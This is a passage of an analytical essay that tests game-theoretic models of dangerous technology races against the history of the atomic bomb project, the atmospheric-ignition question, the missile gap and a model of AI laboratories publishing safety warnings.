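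| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0 |
| 3 | 57% | 12% |
| 5 | 62% | 31% |
| 10 | 73% | 42% |
| 20 | 88% | 46% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

Risk usually rises as a race becomes more decisive, meaning that the state in the lead is more likely to win. A state skips precautions only to gain a lead, so it has no reason to skip them if luck will probably cancel that lead. Once a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about three races in four, making the race more decisive adds little risk.

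In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. If both sides carry out dangerous tests during the race, the loser's carelessness matters too, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both then take fewer precautions. When the two sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, each safety level falls by half, so a 50 per cent risk of disaster becomes 75 per cent. Each side bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but provides only half of the protection.

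The paper argues that the bomb race became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra million dollars would speed up the work. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their progress fairly well. This is a reasonable reading of the record. The further claim that American spending on safety then fell relative to spending on speed has much less support, since the paper gives no figures for safety spending. The paper also treats the end of open publication as a sign that scientists had begun to put speed first. But physicists stopped publishing to keep results from Germany, which is no evidence of how carefully they handled uranium.

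### When a laggard deploys too early

A builder can also be reckless by using a technology before understanding it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) studies two states whose knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state with complete knowledge can deploy safely and win. The loser's payoff is −*e*, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1.

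A simplified version of the choice shows what tempts a state to go early. Let *w* be its chance of winning if it waits, *p* the chance that deploying now ends the race one way or the other, and *d* the chance that it ends in disaster. If the attempt settles nothing, the race continues as before. Deploying now is then better than waiting if

*p* × *e* × (1 − *w*) > *d*.

A laggard might have a 20 per cent chance of winning if it waits, an enmity of 0.8, and a technology that would settle the race half the time but carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster. The left side is 0.32, so it deploys. If it later catches up, its chance of winning by waiting rises to 50 per cent and the left side falls to 0.2. It still deploys, but with better knowledge it can get the same performance at a risk of perhaps 1 per cent. About one in five of the attempts that settle the race would have ended in disaster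 while it was behind, compared with one in 50 after it catches up.

A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, but only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good. If enmity is 0.25, or if deploying would settle the race only 15 per cent of the time, the laggard in the example waits. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who gives up when hopelessly behind but, when a little closer, may see that cutting across the field is the only way to win. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

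At the start of 1945, Germany had strong reasons to gamble. It was losing the war, so it had almost nothing to gain by waiting, and its enmity could hardly have been greater. It did not gamble on a bomb because it had none to deploy, which makes *p* zero. The situation would have been dangerous if Germany had had a crude weapon that its scientists did not fully understand.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful and most dangerous version if the risk is above about 20 per cent, and both always deploy it if the risk is below about 17 per cent. Researchers who reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy it. Safety research is less likely to have this effect between bitter enemies, because they would have deployed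 that version even at the higher risk.

Most accidents hurt mainly the side that has them, and Stafford and colleagues get similar results when they change the model to allow for this. They mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the armed forces moved quickly from biplanes to jets. Haste and the large amount of flying presumably both contributed to these deaths, but the total does not show how many were due to each.

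### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

One possible accident in the bomb project would have hurt everyone. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, was interested in using a fission bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He asked whether the heat of a fission bomb might also set off fusion in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei could fuse and heat the nitrogen around them, and the reaction might spread around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) adds that the physicists also considered nitrogen fusing with hydrogen from water vapour.

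Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to go and see Compton. Compton's later remark about preferring Nazi slavery to such a risk describes his reaction to this news. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. Two nitrogen nuclei, with seven protons each, repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. In an interview transcribed in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

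Teller later had a colleague at Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in detail. The two apparently wrote a first report in 1943, and a fuller one from 1946, written with a third physicist, survives. For a fire in the air to spread, each newly heated region must produce energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the main finding, that these losses are greater than the gains at any temperature. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming in one calculation that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, and the margin of safety became uncomfortably thin at extreme temperatures. But to heat enough air that far, a bomb would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material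 completely, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

Accounts differ on how much doubt remained about whether the atmosphere would catch fire when the Americans tested that bomb in July 1945. Bethe said he had none, and that he was worried about a component he had helped design. Fermi offered bets on the outcome, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. The flash lasted so much longer than James Conant, a chemist who helped to run wartime research, had expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited. Three months later Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty.

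The best-known figure for the risk of igniting the atmosphere comes from Compton, whom the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed in 1959. Horgan gives it as slightly less than one in three million, while others give it as three in a million, about nine times as high. The higher figure would not have been a trivial risk, since with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 it would mean nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe answered that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. Neither figure appears in the surviving calculation, which compares energy gains with losses and does not give a probability.

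Emery-Xu and colleagues present Trinity as a case of speed taking priority over safety, in which the government pressed on despite Teller's fears. This does not fit well with Bethe's recollection that Teller was satisfied three years before the test. Some evidence suggests that the race affected the order of events. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer felt that the prospect of a German bomb forced them to keep building while they tried to quantify the risk. But only a test could create the danger, and they had years to calculate before there was anything to test, so the race does not seem to have cut the checking short.

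The race did affect who could assess the danger. Ord points out that secrecy ruled out outside review, that the people doing the checking wanted the bomb to work, and that nobody had the job of making the best case against going ahead. He suggests that a second team could have studied the question independently. In 1946, before an underwater test, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics from outside the project, wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he was asking how small a risk would be acceptable, which could not be settled by calculating energy losses.

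Ord's strongest evidence is a mistake American physicists made in 1954, when they predicted that a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, would explode with the force of five million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as powerful because one form of lithium in the fuel, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, also reacted. They had worked longer on that design than on the ignition problem, and knew more about fusion by then. If they could still overlook a whole reaction, Ord argues, nobody should have put the chance of a serious error in the earlier work below 1 per cent.

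That is a fair estimate of the chance of some error, but most errors would not have mattered. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the bomb's yield, and anything they left out would make their figure wrong. The ignition calculation only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and its assumptions already made ignition look more likely. To change the conclusion, an error would have had to be very large or involve a process nobody had imagined. A year after the test, the 1946 report acknowledged the second possibility, which it called a "less simple mode of burning", and described further work as "highly desirable". Two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory did that work in 1979 and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

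The Germans had a similar worry. Ord quotes Speer's recollection that Heisenberg gave no final answer when Speer asked whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction. Speer added that Hitler was not pleased by the idea of the Earth turning into a glowing star under his rule, but sometimes joked about it. Speer wrote this long after the war and had a reputation to protect. If Teller's fear had been correct, a German test would have been as deadly as an American one, and the Americans would have had strong reason to send Berlin the calculation, though wartime secrecy would have made that almost unthinkable.

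The physicists' check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a weak test of the models. Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts full precautions when disaster would be this much worse than defeat, and the physicists did keep checking. But the work took only a few theorists and hardly slowed a project that employed 125,000 people. It would have been a real test if the calculation had been inconclusive and settling the question had required a year of experiments on nitrogen while Germany was still fighting.

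### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half and earned them 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on.

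Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The table shows what each player could expect from a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, alongside what people did from the second round on.

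| Maximum risk | Points each if both always play safe | Points each if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, players would have scored far higher if both had always played safe, yet people chose unsafe development more than half the time. Unsafe development is tempting because, against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the race outright. Even at the highest risk level, that choice raises a player's expected points from 59 to about 99.

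Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing early results, and the difference between it and the other two groups is only just statistically significant.

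Their title comes from a later search through the data. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds roughly doubled. Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and loses significance when the analysis leaves out first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimate is that falling behind lowered the odds.

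Players who were behind might also have played unsafe simply to earn more points. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. Fear of losing would lead to the same choice, so the data cannot separate the two motives. The stronger finding, that people respond to carelessness with carelessness, is closer to the step-by-step decline in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It still does not show how much danger a race adds, because no participants developed the technology without a rival.

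## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Better intelligence about Germany would have helped the Allies decide whether to build a bomb, but whether it would have made them build one more carefully is less clear. The disaster risks calculated so far apply to teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Teams that learn their own capability, or their rival's, choose different precautions, often fewer.

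### Three states of knowledge

Take two teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and *e* is enmity. With private information, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's. A weak team will probably lose, so it has little to fear from its own carelessness and something to gain from a higher score. A strong team expects to win and would have to live with the danger it created. In equilibrium a team's safety level is

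*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*),

up to a maximum of 1. To check this, suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Stronger teams are more careful, which squeezes the scores together, so the team overtakes rivals whose capability is up to *ε*(1 + *e*)/*e* higher than its own. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The gain is therefore *εs*(1 + *e*)/*μ*. The cost is *ε* times the chance that it would have won anyway, which is *x*/*μ*. The two are equal when *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*).

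With public information, each team knows both capabilities, and only the gap between them, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up:

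*s* = Δ/*e*,

again up to 1. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

The table gives the probability of disaster in two cases.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill counts for a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill counts for little (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

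In the high-enmity case, public information is more dangerous than private because near-ties are common, and two strong teams that would otherwise have been careful both cut their precautions when they learn they are level. With private information, the winner's safety level is below one half only if both teams are in the bottom half of the range, which happens 25 per cent of the time. With public information, it is below one half whenever the gap between the teams is less than 0.5, which happens 44 per cent of the time.

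In the other case, the range of skill is only 0.5, while a team can add 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. With private information, the strongest possible team has a safety level of only one third, because its rival might be nearly as strong. With public information, a leader that sees a gap of 0.25 can maintain a level of one half. Lower enmity also helps, because a runner-up that minds losing less is easier to deter. If *e* is 1 and *μ* stays at 0.5, the risk is 83 per cent with either kind of information. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 2, the risk is again higher with public information, at 23 per cent compared with 19 per cent with private information.

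In both rows, the race is safest when neither side knows anyone's capability, including its own, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this is always so. But a government that runs a large project can hardly avoid learning about its progress. By 1943 the Americans knew their own progress well and knew little about Germany's, so a good spy would have moved them from private information towards public information.

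### What luck changes

In those calculations the competitor with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the three cases again with luck included, using the decisiveness *m* described earlier. They find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high.

Two level rivals who know that they are level show why. Each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety level by *ε*, its chance rises by *mε*/4, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cost is *ε*/2. The two are equal when

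*s* = 2/(*me*).

If enmity is 0.9, the safety level is 74 per cent when *m* is 3, 37 per cent when *m* is 6 and 11 per cent when *m* is 20. It is zero without luck.

When each side knows only its own progress, a larger role for luck reduces the danger more slowly. The danger then comes from weak teams, which cut precautions because they expect to be well behind. The winner is typically some way ahead of the loser, so a little luck does not change either side's chances much, and neither side changes its precautions much.

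In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the two kinds of information are equally dangerous when *m* is about 6. Public information is safer when *m* is lower and more dangerous when it is higher. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of races and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent. In the extreme case where luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give 49.5 per cent for both kinds of information, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much harm public information can do.

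Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is best early in the development of a new technology, when the effect of extra effort is uncertain, and secrecy near the finish. The advice assumes that both sides are already racing and know what they are racing for. In 1940 neither was certain. British openness about uranium-235 would have revealed not only Britain's progress but also that a bomb was feasible, the fact Frisch and Peierls most wanted to hide from Germany.

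### The missile gap and three other cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, one for each combination of information and gap.

| Case | Information | Gap behind a capable leader | Risk the laggard took, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet long-range missiles | Private | Large | High |
| First satellites | Public | Small | High |
| South African bomb | Private | Small | Low |
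| States without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

The missile case is the best documented. In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other. In October 1957, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He seems to have hoped that the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete, but they hurried instead. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles by 1959.

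American intelligence agencies disagreed for years about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), an internal history, calls three estimates from late 1959 the crucial ones in the controversy and says they gave a realistic date for the first Soviet deployment. Their numbers were far less realistic. One estimate projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. Yet in April 1960 a group of military and civilian analysts reported that the only working Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam.

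Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains why the argument lasted so long. American U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force argued that the missing missiles might be in the rest. Analysts also disputed how much floor space a factory needed to build one. Day writes that the Air Force thought there could be hundreds of missiles, while CIA analysts put the number at no more than a dozen. Daniel Ellsberg, however, told The Real News that he remembered the CIA's official figure in 1961 as about 120 and the State Department's as about 160. The estimates changed often, and some CIA analysts may have thought the number was lower than their agency's official estimate, which would explain part of the difference.

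The missile gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind, and Day shows that the CIA briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told him to ask the Defense Department. Dulles could therefore tell him about Soviet missiles but not how the two sides compared.

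Satellite photographs gradually settled the matter. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) describes its figure of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers as a sharp downward revision. The agencies thought they had good coverage of slightly more than half of the likely areas, so they allowed for sites they had missed. They thought the number was low because the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and Moscow was waiting for a smaller one. The head of Air Force intelligence still argued for about 50 launchers. He took the Soviet bluff as part of his evidence, arguing that Moscow's "aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability".

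A later estimate in the State Department archive says that the Soviet Union deployed its first missile on only four launchers, all at one complex. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 missiles by the time it learned this, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

The case supports the claim that ignorance of a rival can speed up a race, but it fits the model less well in other ways. In the model, a state with private information is unsure of its rival's strength but right on average, and nobody can bluff. The Americans were wrong by a wide margin, partly because Khrushchev misled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but the claims were false, so they could not have done so. Disclosing that they had only four missiles would probably have calmed the Americans, but it would have deprived Khrushchev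 of the leverage he wanted.

The American response to the truth also fits the model poorly. In the model, a leader that discovers a large gap should relax. The United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead, and then multiplied its force by about 25. Some of that growth responded to the future Soviet force, which the agencies expected to reach 75 to 125 launchers by the middle of 1963. But in 1964 they put Soviet strength at only 205 to 235 launchers, far below what the Americans were building. By then this was no longer a technology race, and the number of missiles doesn't show how carefully either side built them.

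The satellite case fits better. Before October 1957 each side knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and everyone could see it. Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, the delayed American project. An American test failed in December, and a satellite reached orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. News of a close rival did make the Americans hurry, but a failed satellite launch harms only the country that attempts it, so there was no shared disaster like the one in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that the risks were low, and mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a reminder that they were not zero. That accident happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon was over.

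South Africa began its nuclear weapons work in 1971, completed its first bomb in 1979 and had five more by 1990, then dismantled them all. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call the bombs thermonuclear, but they were fission weapons.) It kept the programme secret and carried out no nuclear tests, and no neighbour started a programme in response. This hardly looks like a close race, because the two superpowers, whose reaction South Africa feared, had possessed such weapons for decades, and no other country was competing with it to be first. The case is better evidence that a state can avoid starting a race by hiding its work.

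Most states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty allow inspections and do not try to build a bomb, including some that could, such as Argentina and Brazil. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a large gap that everyone can see, which makes racing futile. They also mention that the treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power, and that a state breaking it to build a bomb would risk retaliation. Both of these reasons would apply even if the gap were small.

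In three of the four cases, the evidence is about whether a state joined a race or how fast it went. Only the satellite case comes close to showing that a builder cut corners because it had learned how near its rival was to success.

### What a safety warning reveals

A builder can also disclose its progress without meaning to. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning lets other people protect themselves, but it also gives a rival laboratory a clue about the first laboratory's progress, because advanced projects are more likely to find such dangers. The rival may then bring forward its own research to catch up.

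In Ding's example, 70 per cent of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is above 60 per cent. If every laboratory that found a danger had to publish it, the rival would always speed up. When publication is voluntary, only 18 per cent of advanced laboratories publish, against 28 per cent of the others, because advanced laboratories have a lead to lose. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory is then exactly 60 per cent. This leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not, and in equilibrium it speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

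Rewarding laboratories for publishing does not necessarily make the world safer. With a larger reward, the shares that publish rise to 33 and 50 per cent, but the rival speeds up after every warning. As a result, warnings go from lowering the chance of an accident by 0.02 percentage points to raising it by 0.08 points. Ding finds that it works better to let laboratories also report in confidence to the people who can fix the problem. With the smaller reward, this cuts the rival's response to each public warning from 61 per cent to about 8 per cent and reduces accidents more than six times as much as publishing alone does.

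There is little direct evidence yet that rivals react to warnings. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, but Ding notes that whether a competitor changed its plans as a result cannot be determined from public records. There is better evidence that rivals react to rumours of progress. OpenAI, another AI company, reported that it began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

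The model helps to explain why it would have been so difficult for Washington to warn Berlin that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. German physicists would have taken the warning seriously only if they believed that the Americans understood fission bombs well enough to calculate how hot one would get. Ding's remedy of sending confidential reports to third parties who can reduce the danger by themselves was not available either, because only the German government could have stopped a German test.

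His result also depends on the rival thinking it can overcome the lead. Ding notes that if the lead is too large, news of progress discourages the rival instead.

### How quickly a side learns that its rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the model described earlier in which stopping is permanent, examines knowledge of whether a rival is still racing, rather than of how strong it is. When a firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the rival cannot tell whether the firm is still racing or has already stopped.

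If each firm is certain that the other is rational, slow news that a rival has stopped does little harm. In one example, disaster takes one unit of time on average to occur while anyone is racing. An endless race is possible only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive.

Doubt about whether the rival is rational or a fanatic matters much more. In the next table, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational.

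| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | They may all stop at once, or all race |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | They all race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 units | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

The middle row shows the harm from faster news described earlier, when each firm waits for the other to stop first. If the chance of the rival being rational is below about 5 per cent, even instant news does not help.

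In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. These results imply that some information that makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous also makes a truce easier to keep. When either side can halt the race, seeing the rival's progress makes an agreement possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in their companion paper that outside evaluators could report progress inside firms' laboratories, so that breaches come to light sooner.

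The Allies got proof of the German withdrawal from the Strasbourg papers almost three years after it happened, when the Manhattan Project had less than a year to run. Germany did not want the Americans to stop in return, and took no steps to tell them it had withdrawn.

Even immediate news might not have ended the American project. Fudenberg and Koh show that competition explains only part of how far a technology is developed, since a firm without a competitor still develops it until the danger outweighs the profit. In one of their examples, a lone firm stops at a level of 0.51, and two competing firms go no further than 0.59. The bomb's value to the United States with Germany out of the race would be the equivalent of the lone firm's profit.

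### What better knowledge would have done in 1942 to 1944

Proof of German weakness would probably have changed the pace of the American project more than its outcome. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team gives up, so a leader that learns it is far ahead still finishes but takes more precautions. If *e* is 1, a leader that believes the gap is 0.3 chooses a safety level of 30 per cent, but it takes full precautions if it learns the gap is 1 or more.

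Whether better news of German progress would have made the American project safer depends on the kind of accident. For a fire in the atmosphere, enmity as the model defines it was perhaps 0.01 on the earlier figures. A gap of 0.01 between the two sides is then enough for full precautions, and news from Berlin could not have added to them. An explosion or a radiation leak at a plant would have been far less bad than losing the war. In that case, better news could have led to a slower and safer schedule. The Americans also built several kinds of plant at once, partly because any one of them might fail. Without fear of a German bomb, they could have tried them in turn and might have saved money. But the model treats the rival as the only reason for haste, and the United States was also at war with Japan.

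Proof of Allied progress would have affected Germany differently depending on when it arrived. If the German Army had read the MAUD report before its meetings of December 1941, it would have learned that a capable enemy expected a bomb in about two years and that neither side was far ahead. Public information is most dangerous when rivals are this close.

By 1943 the gap was too large for a sprint to close. In the model, a runner-up can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution, so it has no chance if the gap is greater than 1. The German project was in a similar position, since it had few precautions whose removal would have saved years. Any sprint would have required a much larger budget, which the model does not allow for because Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both treat capability as fixed.

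The Soviet Union is the nearest thing to a test, because its spies reported on the Manhattan Project during the war. Emery-Xu and colleagues, drawing on Ord, think this spying saved it a year or two. Yet it kept its own project small and began a crash programme only after the Americans had used the bomb. It was fighting for survival until 1945 and could not spare the resources. The same was true of Germany from 1943. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union was an American ally at the time and had less to fear from an American bomb than Germany did.

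None of these race models includes the question that most troubled the Allies, which was whether Germany was trying to build a bomb at all. Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, in which nobody knows anyone's capability, can be extended to cover it. Suppose that each builder thinks there is a probability *h* that it has a rival. It wins for certain if it is alone and half the time if it is not, so its chance of winning is 1 − *h*/2. Cutting precautions by *ε* helps only if there is a rival, and is then worth *εse*/*μ* as before. The gain equals the cost when

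*s* = *μ*(1 − *h*/2)/(*eh*).

The table uses *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the values that gave a 50 per cent risk for two teams certain of each other's existence.

| Probability that there is a rival | Risk of disaster from each builder's project if it wins |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 67% or less | 0 |

On these numbers, a builder that sees one chance in three that it is alone should take full precautions. In the earlier examples, the Allies had reason to stop building only if they put the chance of a German project below 8 per cent, or even 2 per cent. The British doubts of late 1943 could therefore have justified a more careful project even if they were far too weak to justify ending it. Groves's reply to Dill, that he could not accept a German failure as final, was a much stronger reason to continue than to hurry.

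Under the same formula, knowledge can also raise the risk. If each builder thinks the chance of a rival is one half, it takes full precautions. If it could learn the truth, half the time it would find that it had a rival, and the risk would then jump to 50 per cent. Knowledge would have made the Allies safer because the truth about Germany was reassuring. It would also have let them consider not building the bomb at all, a choice that these models do not include.

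## Whether a race stops when the rival drops out

Einstein, Frisch and Peierls wanted the Allies to have an answer to a German bomb. But work on the Allied bomb sped up as the German threat faded, which suggests that the project had other purposes too. The British thought the threat had faded by the end of 1943, and most of the Americans involved thought so a year later. American spending was more than a hundred times higher in the last three years than in the first three, and according to Ord, 51 per cent of the total was spent in 1944 alone.

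There are four likely reasons the United States kept building the bomb after Germany dropped out. It could use the bomb against Japan, it had already spent much of the money, officials had reasons of their own to finish, and some of them saw the Soviet Union as the next rival. The race models treat a country as a single player with fixed payoffs, and most of these explanations conflict with some part of that assumption.

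### A second target

American planners were thinking of Japan before they had good evidence that Germany had dropped out. The Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the project, discussed the first target on 5 May 1943, according to its *Minutes of Meetings*. Most members favoured a concentration of Japanese warships at Truk, in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but others wanted a target where the bomb, if it failed to explode, would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. They chose the Japanese because they thought the Germans would learn more from an unexploded bomb than the Japanese would.

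Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, interprets the committee's choice of a target other than Germany as a form of nuclear deterrence. That seems too strong, since the committee was worried about giving away the bomb's design and the minutes do not mention retaliation. But fear of a German project was still a reason to use the bomb against another country.

Seven weeks later Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis "would shift if we had in mind use against Japan", as Wellerstein quotes him. Bush noted afterwards that he had probably not got the point across. One likely difference between deterring Germany and bombing Japan was the deadline. A deterrent had to be ready by the time Germany had a bomb, while a weapon against Japan had to be ready before Japan surrendered. Good news about Germany would relax only the first deadline.

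Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target "was always expected to be Japan". "Always" is probably an exaggeration, though some evidence supports him. In late 1943 the project chose the B-29, a bomber meant for the Pacific, but Makhijani reports that the head of the Army Air Forces insisted on an American aircraft, which makes the choice weaker evidence. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan after "mature consideration". However, Wellerstein sees some signs that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany if he had had one in early 1945.

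This explanation requires the least change to the models. The United States could have been a single player with fixed payoffs throughout, in a game with more than two countries.

### Money already spent

The expected cost rose as the work went on. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, records that Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December 1942, after a report that itemised $500 million. By May 1943 the Military Policy Committee had an estimate of about $850 million. The committee decided not to report the new estimate to higher authority until it reviewed the figures in about August, because they were still uncertain and it might cut some of the plants.

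Continuing a project only because of what it has already cost is the sunk cost fallacy. But past spending can give a government a good reason to finish, because it reduces what is left to pay and makes success more likely. The earlier formula for Germany, in which building is worthwhile if *s*(*V* + *tD*) > *k*, shows how. Here *s* is the American chance of success, *t* the German chance and *k* the cost still to come. The table uses invented values of 10 for *V*, the bomb's worth whether or not the rival has one, and 30 for *D*, its extra worth if the rival does.

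| Situation | *s* | *t* | Cost still to come | Worth of building | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942, fearing a German bomb | 50% | 50% | 10 | 12.5 | Build |
| 1942, sure that Germany is out | 50% | 0 | 10 | 5 | Do not build |
| Early 1945, sure that Germany is out | 90% | 0 | 3 | 9 | Finish |

On these numbers, a country that would start only because of a German threat is still better off finishing if that threat disappears, because its payoffs change as the project advances. Reassuring news about Germany can therefore stop the project only if it arrives early. Construction took two-thirds of the American money, and 89 per cent for the largest separation plant, so most of the saving from stopping was gone once the plants were built.

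This explanation still works only if the bomb had another use. In February 1945 the War Department told a congressional subcommittee that it had spent $1.2 billion, about two-thirds of the final cost. If the bomb had no other use, so that *V* was zero, spending the remaining $600 million or so would have been a waste.

### Officials who had to justify the cost

Meanwhile, Congress was asking what the money was for. On 25 February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" among its members in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed to show him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for now. The War Department had already turned away Harry Truman's Senate committee, which wanted to visit the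 plutonium works.

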